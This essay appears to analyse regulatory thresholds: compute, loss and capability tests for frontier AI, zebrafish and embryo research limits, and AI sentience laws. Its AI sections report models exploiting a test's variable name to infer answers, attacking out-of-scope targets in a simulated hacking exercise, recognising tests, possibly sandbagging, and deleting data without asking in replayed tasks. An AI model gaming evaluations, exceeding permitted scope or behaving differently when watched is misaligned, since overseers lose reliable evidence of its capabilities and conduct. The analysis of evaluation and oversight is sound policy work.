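McCandlish does not think a lower number would be enough either. He wants regulation to take account of what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research. On the day of his statement, Anthropic also published its models' pretraining loss, which is their prediction error after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had released his company's figures a month earlier and suggested that laboratories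 adopt common limits based partly on loss. Better algorithms lower a model's loss even when its compute stays the same, so a limit on loss would not go out of date the way 10^26 has. But Kaplan points out that reinforcement learning does not affect this measure. A developer could make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

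## Thresholds based on capability tests

A law can also base its threshold on what a finished model can do. Experts write a test of a dangerous skill, and extra duties begin once a model scores above a fixed mark. Such a threshold covers gains that compute and pretraining loss don't measure, such as those from reinforcement learning, because those gains show up in the model's answers. A training run has a single total of operations, but a model's test score depends on which test the developer chose, which version of the model it tested and how hard it tried to get a good result.

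### Company thresholds and the law

AI companies wrote the most detailed capability thresholds themselves, in safety frameworks that began as voluntary policies. OpenAI tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before releasing it. For a Critical model, it must also reduce the risks sufficiently during development, even if it plans no release. According to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026), Google DeepMind has five "Critical Capability Levels".

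These thresholds describe what a model can do rather than set a test score. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns AI that automates research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if AI progress, measured by compute and efficiency together, is normally ninefold in a year, doubling its speed would mean 81-fold progress (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

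None of the AI laws described so far sets a test score that triggers duties. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because its systemic-risk category is based on capability and the Commission can designate a model regardless of its compute. SB 53 gives companies' own thresholds some legal force by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Ziosi and her co-authors describe this approach as trusting companies to design their risk practices while government bodies verify their claims. Much of what a framework requires therefore depends on the developer's own tests, and developers have a reason to publish loose frameworks because they must follow them. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May that applies parts of its own policy to California's law and the EU's code of practice.

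OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to Downes's (2026) commentary on the proposal, the company refers to perplexity as a measure of progress. Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's prediction error, so if laboratories measure it before reinforcement learning, it has the same gap as pretraining loss. Downes thinks the proposal effectively sets no limits.

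### From a description to a score

A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the company tests the model's laboratory knowledge instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released in September, describes four such tests. One has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Human experts averaged 22.1 per cent, and OpenAI set its mark at 31 per cent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.8 per cent.

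Astra exceeded OpenAI's mark on three of the four tests, and as a precaution the company treats the model as High. Capability tests still measure a proxy for the danger, although a much closer one than compute. A model that can answer written questions about a failed experiment may not be able to help a beginner at a laboratory bench, and OpenAI says that studies in real laboratories could change its conclusion.

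### Choosing the tests

OpenAI used to run three tests for the Critical level in biology. In Astra's system card, it retired two and added three, and Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests. The retired tests had faults. In one, some early versions of the model worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a variable in the test's software. Astra also scored below the threshold on both retired tests, so changing the tests did not change the result.

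OpenAI also chose the marks, which it says is difficult. For the three new tests, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra came closest to a mark on the older test that OpenAI kept, which involves predicting how well altered virus shells will package. It scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. Astra would have exceeded a mark of 0.5, and OpenAI calls the current mark preliminary.

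The company may also retire two of the four tests for the High level because models now do too well on them to show further progress. Astra exceeded the mark on both, so without them it would have exceeded the mark on one test and missed it on the other. Replacing such tests makes sense for a researcher who wants to compare new models, but they still work for a legal threshold because they can show whether a model has exceeded the mark.

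### Refusals and hidden versions

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and these refusals lower a model's score on a capability test if they are counted as wrong answers. On a 60-question test of practical know-how related to biological weapons, Astra answered 63 per cent correctly, below OpenAI's mark of 80 per cent. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. Those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or incomplete answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from its own scores, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent.

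| Treatment of refusals | Astra's score | Above the 80 per cent mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 63% | No |
| Leave them out | 86% | Yes |
| Count them as correct | 90% | Yes |

OpenAI uses the highest figure to avoid underestimating the model. If a law didn't cover refusals, a developer could use the lowest figure and get below the threshold by training the model to refuse more often. That would make ordinary use safer, but anyone who got round the refusals could still use the model's knowledge. The European Commission avoids this problem under the AI Act by ignoring safeguards when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk.

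A developer can also test a "helpful-only" version of its model, which it has not trained to refuse requests. If the model's parameters are secret, outsiders cannot easily make this version themselves, so they depend on the developer to supply it, as OpenAI did for SecureBio.

### How hard the tester tries

A model does better with more time, better tools and more attempts. If it solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, it will solve the problem at least once in ten attempts with a probability of

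1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent

The security company Irregular gave Astra ten long hacking exercises. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59 per cent. Both figures are accurate, but Astra would exceed a legal threshold of 75 per cent only if the law counted exercises solved at least once rather than the average success rate.

The result of a capability test depends just as much on how long the test runs. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser, using up to 64 copies of the model in parallel. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. That success was against a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official release.

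OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more capability. Rushed testing can also underestimate a model. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. It also extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six to avoid rushed work, but a model can improve considerably in six months.

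### Two borderline decisions

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. (OpenAI has since brought in outside assessors to work on its premises, as it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but to study alignment, safeguards and monitoring.)

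In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, a threshold in its policy at the time for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to identify the risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so it still did most of what the threshold would have required.

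OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

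The evidence could also have supported a less strict classification. OpenAI's own experts had watched Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. What counts as "many" systems is also a matter of judgement. OpenAI chose the stricter reading although it was burdensome, pausing work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and extending its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of such monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the computation being monitored. The decision shows that a company will sometimes classify its own model strictly, though OpenAI made it weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, when a lenient classification would have been hard to defend.

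In the same system card, OpenAI placed Astra below its High threshold for self-improvement. Astra had fixed 78 per cent of 41 real bugs that had taken the company's researchers hours or days to solve. OpenAI says this is below its cutoff, but its description of the test does not give the cutoff, so readers cannot tell how close the result was. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework does not cover the details of the tests either.

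### Anthropic's revised thresholds

Two weeks after its decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy that contained the AI R&D-4 threshold. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research. To reach the nearest threshold, which is much higher, a model would have to replace the company's entire research staff or double the speed of progress.

Anthropic also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* previously allowed it to deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not implement adequate protections in time. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if a careful developer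 paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

The timing does not show that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid it. A rewrite of this size was presumably under way before the decision on Opus 4.6, and some duties became broader. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months covering all its released models, whether or not they cross a threshold. Still, Anthropic found a threshold hard to apply and then replaced it, with the approval of its own board. If a statute had set the threshold, Anthropic would have had to persuade a legislature or a regulator to change it.

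### Selective testing on a leaderboard

The best evidence that companies use their freedom over tests comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that a visitor puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the more helpful answer, and the votes count towards each model's rating.

Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model in private and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period they studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the standard scale for such ratings, a lead of 100 points means winning

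1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 64 per cent

of direct comparisons, when evenly matched models would each win half. Singh and colleagues then entered several private versions in the real Arena. Even a few produced large gains, including when the models were identical or nearly so.

Identical models can get different scores because each score partly depends on luck. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest is equally far below it.

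The companies in the Arena wanted high scores, whereas a legal threshold gives developers a reason to want low ones. A developer that could test ten versions and report one would report the lowest score. Low scores are also easier to get, because a short time limit and a poor prompt may be enough to produce one, while a high score requires ability or luck. For this reason, a score above a threshold is usually much stronger evidence that a model has a capability than a score below it is that the model lacks it.

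High scores can still mislead if the model's training data included the answers. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorised some of them. The company built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor.

Commercial pressure limits how far a developer can pursue low scores, because customers pay for skills that are also dangerous. A company that advertises the best programming model on the market will struggle to explain a poor result on a hacking test. The pressure is weaker in biology, where few customers need the knowledge that worries regulators.

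### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. This can happen because its training text includes material about AI testing and because artificial scenarios often contain oddities.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, searched Astra's written reasoning for signs that the model was aware of being tested. At one high reasoning-effort setting, Astra expressed this awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent. These figures count only awareness that the models put into words. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in these tests was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

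Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise, where it sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected Astra's actions. If the model attacked only because it recognised that the targets were fake, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones.

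A model's ability to detect that it is being tested is less of a problem for tests of ability than for tests of behaviour. The model still needs knowledge of virology to score well on a virology test, so a high score remains informative. A low score is less informative because a model could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

### What would correspond to a road test

OpenAI tested Astra in conditions close to real use by replaying 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. It gave Astra each conversation up to the last step and let it take that step, while another model simulated the responses of the software tools. A monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for the previous model.

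The replay was fairly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be chance. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original records, which came from a mixture of models. In tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags.

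A regulator cannot use a replay of office work to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold for biology, because employees fixing software do not ask for help with a pathogen. Volkswagen's cheating was easier to detect because its cars emitted too much on ordinary journeys.

Tests can also miss rare events. The monitor found no case of the most serious kind, in which misbehaviour is part of a broader plan. When an event does not occur in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For 54,218 tasks, that limit is about one in 18,000. If the monitor misses nothing and the tasks are typical, a rate just under the limit would mean about 55,000 cases in a billion tasks.

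A developer can collect far more data after releasing a model than before, much as the EU now collects data from fuel meters in new cars. OpenAI monitors all outside use of Astra with tools. But fuel meters measure a harm that builds up gradually, so the EU can tighten its rules before most of the damage occurs. With a model that can help make a weapon, the first clear evidence from real use might be an attack. Months without an incident may also mean only that nobody capable of misusing the model has tried. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't monitor how they use it or recall it.

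Releasing a model in stages gives some evidence at lower risk. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first, and then extend it to more people doing defensive work. Such testers can find out what the model can do, which helps in applying a capability threshold. They reveal much less about what attackers would do with it, because OpenAI chose them for being trustworthy.

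## Sentience and development limits in animal and embryo research

Laws on animal and embryo research try to protect beings that can suffer or that have reached a morally important stage of development. They identify these beings by proxies such as species, age and the ability to feed. Researchers have worked close to these legal limits for decades, and many explain in print why they stopped where they did.

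### When a zebrafish becomes an animal

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* protects vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) used in research. A laboratory that wants to use them must have the project independently evaluated and keep records of the animals. The Directive covers fish once they can feed independently, a stage zebrafish reach about 120 hours after fertilisation.

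*Becoming Legal Animals*, an essay from a British research project, traces the choice of feeding as the threshold to a panel that advised the European Food Safety Authority in 2005. The panel reasoned that pain evolved to teach animals to avoid danger. A larva that finds its own food also meets predators and can learn from injury, so its pain circuits may be working by then. Feeding is also a more practical test than the growth of a particular brain structure. A laboratory vet quoted in the essay doubted that what a fish feels changes much from one day to the next.

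The age of 120 hours is itself a proxy for feeding. According to Norecopa's *EU Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes*, EU law does not fix an exact age, and laboratories use 120 hours by convention. (A 2020 Commission decision also uses five days, but for reporting statistics.) Fish develop faster in warm water, so the convention assumes a temperature of 28.5°C. A rule of thumb from a 1995 guide to zebrafish development by Kimmel and colleagues gives the time needed to reach the same stage at another temperature, T:

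hours = 120 ÷ (0.055 × T − 0.57)

Embryos reach the development limit at about 140 hours at 26°C and about 111 hours at 30°C. A laboratory that always stops at 120 hours therefore stops early in cool water and slightly late in warm water.

### Experiments that end at 120 hours

Some researchers say they keep their experiments below the threshold for authorisation. *Anti–Inflammatory and Antioxidant Properties of the Ethanol Extract of Clerodendrum Cyrtophyllum Turcz*, a 2020 study of a plant extract, used hatched larvae from the third day, ended every experiment at 120 hours and noted that European law required no authorisation. *A novel quinazolinone insulin receptor inhibitor*, a 2026 cancer study, gives the same reason for having no licence. Its injection experiments ran from 48 to 120 hours.

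It is unclear how many zebrafish studies stop before 120 hours. In *The zebrafish in toxicology*, Lima, Gusso and colleagues (2026) classified articles published from 2014 to 2024. Of those they sorted by life stage, 41 per cent used embryos up to 72 hours old and 34 per cent used larvae aged 3 to 29 days, a range that includes fish on both sides of the 120-hour limit. The share that stopped before 120 hours could therefore be from roughly 41 to 76 per cent. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because some studies that began with embryos followed them for longer.

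The law explains only part of this preference. Authors in China and the United States, where the Directive does not apply, wrote nearly half of the articles that Lima and colleagues analysed. Zebrafish are also practical to study, because a single pair produces hundreds of eggs a week and researchers can watch organs form through the transparent body.

Regulators also encourage experiments at early stages of development. The EU's Joint Research Centre coordinated the validation of a toxicity test that exposes zebrafish embryos to a chemical for 96 hours. The Centre expects the test to reduce the use of older fish, and notes that it falls outside the Directive because the embryos do not yet feed.

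American policy for federally funded research sets an earlier threshold than European law. NIH's *Guidelines for Animal Study Proposals using Zebrafish* (2026) treat the fish as animals from hatching, at about 72 hours, but note that new hatchlings still live off their yolk. The University of Wisconsin–Madison accordingly tells its researchers to count every zebrafish from the fourth day. If researchers time their experiments to stay below the legal threshold, European experiments should cluster just before 120 hours and American ones should not. The life-stage categories that Lima and colleagues used are too broad to test this.

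The European Commission once suggested moving the threshold to 72 hours. The European Animal Research Association (EARA), which represents research organisations, reports that it and the European Zebrafish Society persuaded the Commission to drop the idea by challenging its science. They had a good argument under the existing rule, which depends on independent feeding, because a larva living on yolk does not yet feed independently, but this doesn't settle whether feeding is the right criterion.

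### Evidence of pain in young larvae

Lopez-Luna, Al-Jubouri and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of stress, fear and anxiety on the nociceptive responses*, tested larvae five days after fertilisation. They describe larvae of this age as unprotected because, in their account, feeding starts on day six. They filmed groups of 25 larvae for ten minutes, added dilute acetic acid to the water and filmed them again. After the acid was added, the larvae changed their swimming speed and spent less time active. When the water also contained lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, the acid made no significant difference.

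Other larvae spent a minute out of the water, or smelled a substance that injured fish release, before the acid was added. They showed no significant reaction to the acid either. In mammals, stress can suppress pain through signals from the brain, and Lopez-Luna and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism already works in five-day-old fish. However, an animal that is already moving less has less room to slow down, which could explain part of the result.

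Curtright, Rosser and colleagues (2015) found in *Modeling Nociception in Zebrafish* that larvae avoid places that are too hot or too cold. They think this avoidance probably involves the brain as well as the spinal cord, which would make it more than a simple reflex.

None of these experiments can show that a larva feels anything, because animals can detect and avoid damage (nociception) without conscious pain. A 2025 review, *Zebrafish as an Integrative Model for Central Nervous System Research*, accepts that the youngest fish pull away from harmful stimuli but considers an accompanying emotional experience unlikely because the forebrain is immature. The Liverpool evidence also comes from the fifth day, so it casts more doubt on an experiment that ends at 119 hours than on one that ends at 48 hours.

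Lopez-Luna and colleagues wanted to find out whether young larvae could replace adult fish in pain research. The more closely larvae resemble adults, the better they work as replacements, but the weaker the reason for leaving them unprotected. AWRN's *Activity reduced by noxious chemical stimulation*, a summary of related work from the same laboratory, also describes this tension.

### The case that the law is working

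A researcher who stops at 120 hours may be doing what the legislature wanted. The Directive's long-term aim is to replace live animals in research altogether, and until then scientists are meant to choose species with the lowest capacity for pain. Britain's national body for reducing animal experiments, NC3Rs, counts immature vertebrates as "partial replacement" in *The 3Rs*, alongside fruit flies and worms. In *Recommendations of the Polish Zebrafish Society on the use of the zebrafish*, Podlasz, Migocka-Patrzałek and colleagues (2026) advise scientists to use fish that do not yet feed and to move to older ones only if no suitable alternative exists.

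The Directive also stops scientists from avoiding regulation by carrying out a procedure before the animal reaches the protected stage. It covers a procedure on a younger animal if the animal will live into that stage and is likely to suffer as a result. If a scientist damages a fish embryo on day two in a way likely to cause later suffering, the work is unregulated only if she kills the fish before it reaches the protected stage.

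Replacement could still increase total suffering, because laboratories use larvae in large numbers. When 1,000 larvae replace ten mice, suffering falls only if the average larva suffers less than a hundredth as much as the average mouse. That is plausible for embryos without a working forebrain but harder to be sure of on day five. Message and Greenhough (2019), in *But It's Just a Fish*, interviewed a British government inspector who hesitantly recommended zebrafish over mice. She said that fish are less sentient as far as anyone knows, but that nobody does know. She also said that most people would probably be more comfortable with the use of fish.

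The preference for young fish also limits what scientists learn. Lima and colleagues found that the emphasis on early stages has left a gap in research on long-term poisoning, which five-day experiments cannot fill.

On balance, stopping experiments early looks more like a real reduction in harm than regulatory arbitrage. Researchers do it deliberately and report the ages truthfully, and a two-day-old embryo probably suffers less than an adult fish or a mouse. This argument is weakest for experiments that use the last hours before legal protection begins, when the animals differ least from protected ones.

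### Rats, mice and birds in American law

The US Animal Welfare Act sets standards for housing, veterinary care and pain relief. It covers hamsters and guinea pigs but excludes three groups of animals bred for research: birds, rats of the genus *Rattus* and mice of the genus *Mus*. Evidence about sentience does not justify this difference, since a rat is at least as likely to feel pain as a hamster.

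The exclusion began in the early 1970s as a Department of Agriculture regulation. In 2000 the department settled a lawsuit by agreeing to consider covering these animals. Research organisations objected to the cost, and in 2002 Congress wrote the exclusion into the Act itself.

Most laboratory mammals therefore fall outside the country's main animal welfare law. Larry Carbone, a laboratory-animal vet, estimated in 2021 that American laboratories used about 111 million rats and mice a year, more than 99 per cent of the mammals they used. Other estimates are far lower, partly because laboratories do not have to report animals that the Act excludes, which leaves the true number uncertain.

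The federal funding policy that protects newly hatched zebrafish also covers rats and mice, so most university laboratories must meet similar standards anyway. The gap matters mainly for companies that take no federal money. The table compares the three sets of rules.

| Animal in a laboratory | EU Directive | US federal funding policy | US Animal Welfare Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish, four days old | No | Yes | No |
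| Adult zebrafish | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mouse bred for research | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hamster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Octopus | Yes | No | No |

The Act's exclusion of mice does not seem to be the main reason scientists use them. Mice make up about half of the animals used in experiments in Europe, where the law protects them, and scientists everywhere value their short generations and well-studied genes. Legislators left out the animals that would have been the most expensive to include, so the exclusion reflects existing practice more than it shapes it.

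### The 14-day limit on human embryos

In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a ban on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. At around 14 days, a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking the future axis of the body. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so some philosophers argue that it is not yet a single individual. It also has no nerve cells, so the limit falls well before sentience could plausibly begin.

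For a quarter of a century the British limit barely affected researchers, because they could not keep embryos alive for much more than a week. In 2016 teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and then stopped because of the rule. As culture methods improved, the limit began to hold back research. Compute thresholds have gone out of date in the opposite way, because they no longer cover the models they were meant to cover.

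Scientists soon asked to culture human embryos for longer. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many funders and journals follow, removed culture beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research and called for public discussion. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator backed extending the limit to 28 days, which only Parliament can do.

### Embryo models

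Researchers can also study early development using stem-cell-based embryo models instead of embryos. These are three-dimensional structures that form from stem cells and resemble an embryo. They are made without fertilisation, so a law that defines an embryo by fertilisation may not cover them.

A 14-day limit also fits embryo models badly, because a model's age may not match its stage of development. In 2023 a team at Israel's Weizmann Institute grew a model that resembled a 14-day-old embryo after only about eight days. Its structure had already reached the limit, although counting from the day the cells came together would have allowed about six more days.

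Governments regulate embryo models differently. According to Particle.news' *ISSCR Issues Updated Guidelines to Regulate Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models*, Australia treats models of the blastocyst (the hollow ball of cells that forms about five days after fertilisation) as embryos. Britain relies on a code of practice written by the Progress Educational Trust, a charity, and Cambridge Reproduction, a university research network.

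The ISSCR's 2021 guidelines required stricter review for "integrated" embryo models, which included the cells that normally form supporting tissues such as the placenta, than for "non-integrated" models, which lacked them. A laboratory could therefore get lighter review by leaving out one type of cell. BioNews' *Complexity without ethics* reports that some supposedly simpler models developed complex, advanced structures, so the cells a model started with were a poor guide to how it would develop.

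In August 2025 the society dropped the distinction. Its new guidelines (ISSCR, 2025) require a scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and appropriate oversight for every three-dimensional model. They prohibit transferring any of these models into a human or animal uterus, or growing one outside the body to the point where it might be able to survive.

Researchers can no longer avoid review by changing what an embryo model is made from. But committees must judge each project, and two committees may accept different endpoints for the same model. The guidelines also have no legal force of their own, so they depend on universities, funders and journals to apply them.

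### Altered nuclear transfer

In 2004, William Hurlbut, a physician at Stanford University and a member of President George W. Bush's bioethics council, proposed obtaining embryonic stem cells from an entity designed so that it would never count as an embryo. These cells can turn into any tissue of the body, but scientists obtained them by destroying embryos, and Congress had barred federal money for research that did so. Hurlbut wanted a method that opponents of embryo destruction could accept.

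Hurlbut's proposal, altered nuclear transfer, is a modified form of cloning. In ordinary cloning, a scientist replaces an egg's nucleus with the nucleus of a body cell, and the egg begins to develop like an embryo. Hurlbut would first disable a gene in the body cell that later development requires. He argued that the product would lack the capacity for organised growth from the start, and would resemble certain tumours that contain several kinds of tissue but were never organisms. On this view, scientists could take stem cells from it without destroying an embryo.

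Alexander Meissner and Rudolf Jaenisch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the idea in mice and published the results in *Nature* in 2006. They chose Cdx2, a gene needed to form the outer layer of the blastocyst, which attaches to the womb and becomes part of the placenta. They inserted DNA that suppressed Cdx2 into mouse skin cells, then transferred the cells' nuclei into eggs. The resulting blastocysts were abnormal and could not implant in the womb, but they readily yielded stem cells. Meissner and Jaenisch had designed the inserted DNA so that they could remove it later, and removing it restored Cdx2 in the stem cells.

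The experiment showed that the method works technically, but not whether the abnormal blastocysts were embryos. Douglas Melton, George Daley and Charles Jennings had already objected in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2004 that the loss of Cdx2 is no scientific reason to call the result anything other than an embryo. A mouse embryo without the gene still develops to the blastocyst stage and fails only afterwards. On this view, Hurlbut's method would create a defective embryo that is certain to die.

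Hurlbut could reply that the defect is present from the first cell, so the product never has an embryo's potential. But some naturally conceived embryos also carry genetic faults that will kill them before birth, and few people who oppose destroying embryos would exclude those from protection. The removable DNA also strengthens the objection, because if only one reversible change separates the product from an ordinary cloned embryo, the product looks more like an embryo with a part switched off than a different kind of thing.

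The dispute lost most of its practical importance within two years. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells directly into cells much like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 his team and another did the same with human cells. This method uses no egg and produces nothing that resembles an embryo, so it avoids the moral objection however "embryo" is defined.

### Crabs and octopuses

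Britain has extended legal recognition of sentience to more animals after reviewing the evidence. In 2021 the government was preparing an animal sentience law that covered only vertebrates. It commissioned a review from Jonathan Birch and colleagues at the London School of Economics, who examined more than 300 studies of cephalopods and of decapods, the group that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimps.

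Birch and colleagues judged each group of animals against eight criteria. Four concern the nervous system: whether the animal has receptors for harmful stimuli, brain regions that combine information, connections between the two, and responses that painkillers or anaesthetics change. The other four concern behaviour. In an essay carried by YFile, a Canadian university's news site, Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews describe several signs of this kind. An animal may tend a wound, give up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus only once the stimulus becomes severe, or prefer a place where it has received pain relief. (An octopus cannot have learned these signs from human writing, as an AI model can.)

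The review found very strong evidence of sentience in octopuses and strong evidence in true crabs. The evidence was weaker for other groups, including some shrimps, often because few scientists had studied them. Birch and colleagues still recommended including all cephalopods and decapods, since a lack of studies is not evidence that an animal feels nothing. Parliament included both groups in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

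The Act has modest direct effects. It sets up a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare when making policy, and it places no duties on fishmongers or laboratories. British law on animal experiments already protected cephalopods, and the Act did not extend that protection to crabs. A scientist can still switch to an unlisted animal such as a fruit fly. But the Act lets ministers add other invertebrates by regulation, so the government can include insects without a new Act of Parliament if the evidence that they are sentient becomes strong enough.

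## Sentience indicators as legal thresholds for AI

No American law appears to give developers duties because an AI system might be sentient, and the EU's AI Act doesn't either. Several American states have ruled out legal status for AI in advance. The claim that developers would game a sentience threshold is therefore a prediction, based on what they already do to models for other reasons and on how people have responded to other thresholds.

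### Laws that rule out AI personhood

Since 2022, legislators in 12 US states have introduced bills to deny AI legal personhood, the ability to hold rights and bear responsibilities. Four of the bills have become law (Alexander and Caviola, *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, 2026). The first, Idaho's, predates ChatGPT and covered AI only incidentally, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's House passed a similar bill by 93 votes to 2, and the governor signed it in 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*, 2026).

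A law can deny an AI system legal personhood without denying that it is sentient. Idaho does not treat a dog as a legal person, but it still punishes cruelty to dogs. A state that denies personhood to AI systems could, in principle, still require developers to protect the systems' welfare.

Newer bills go further. Missouri's *HB 1769* would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would do much the same, and its definition of AI, anything "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", would include systems that nobody has designed yet. It would also stop AI systems from marrying, owning property or running a company (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The Ohio Senate's web page lists the bill as still in a House committee. In September 2026, a Kentucky legislator announced a bill that would also stop people from using AI to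 avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

Many supporters of these bills worry about liability. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill, which passed the state House 94 to 2, wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) accepts this concern but objects that none of the laws expires or requires a scientific review. It suggests making them lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them. If a law permanently declared AI non-sentient, no test result could trigger a duty, so developers would have no sentience threshold to game.

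A New York law signed in October 2026 forbids companion chatbots from suggesting to children that the chatbots are real people with emotions, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. From January, developers must therefore suppress behaviour with users under 18 that a sentience law might count as evidence of sentience.

### The indicator method

A legislature that wanted to protect sentient AI would have to decide what to measure. The best-known candidate is a list of 14 indicators of consciousness that the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long published with a large group of colleagues in 2023. They derived the indicators from scientific theories of human consciousness, translating the kind of information processing important to each theory into features an engineer can look for. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports their conclusion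 that no AI system of the time was conscious, but that no obvious technical barrier prevented building one with the indicators.

The method assumes computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness whether neurons or chips perform them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Butlin, Long and colleagues adopted this as a working hypothesis because it makes the question of AI consciousness testable.

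One indicator is recurrent processing. In human vision, signals travel from early brain areas to later ones and back, and some neuroscientists think experience depends on the return signals. In software, an assessor would check whether a later stage of processing sends its output back to an earlier one. A typical language model passes each token through its layers in one direction, but each token it produces becomes part of its input. Whether this counts as recurrence depends on the definition.

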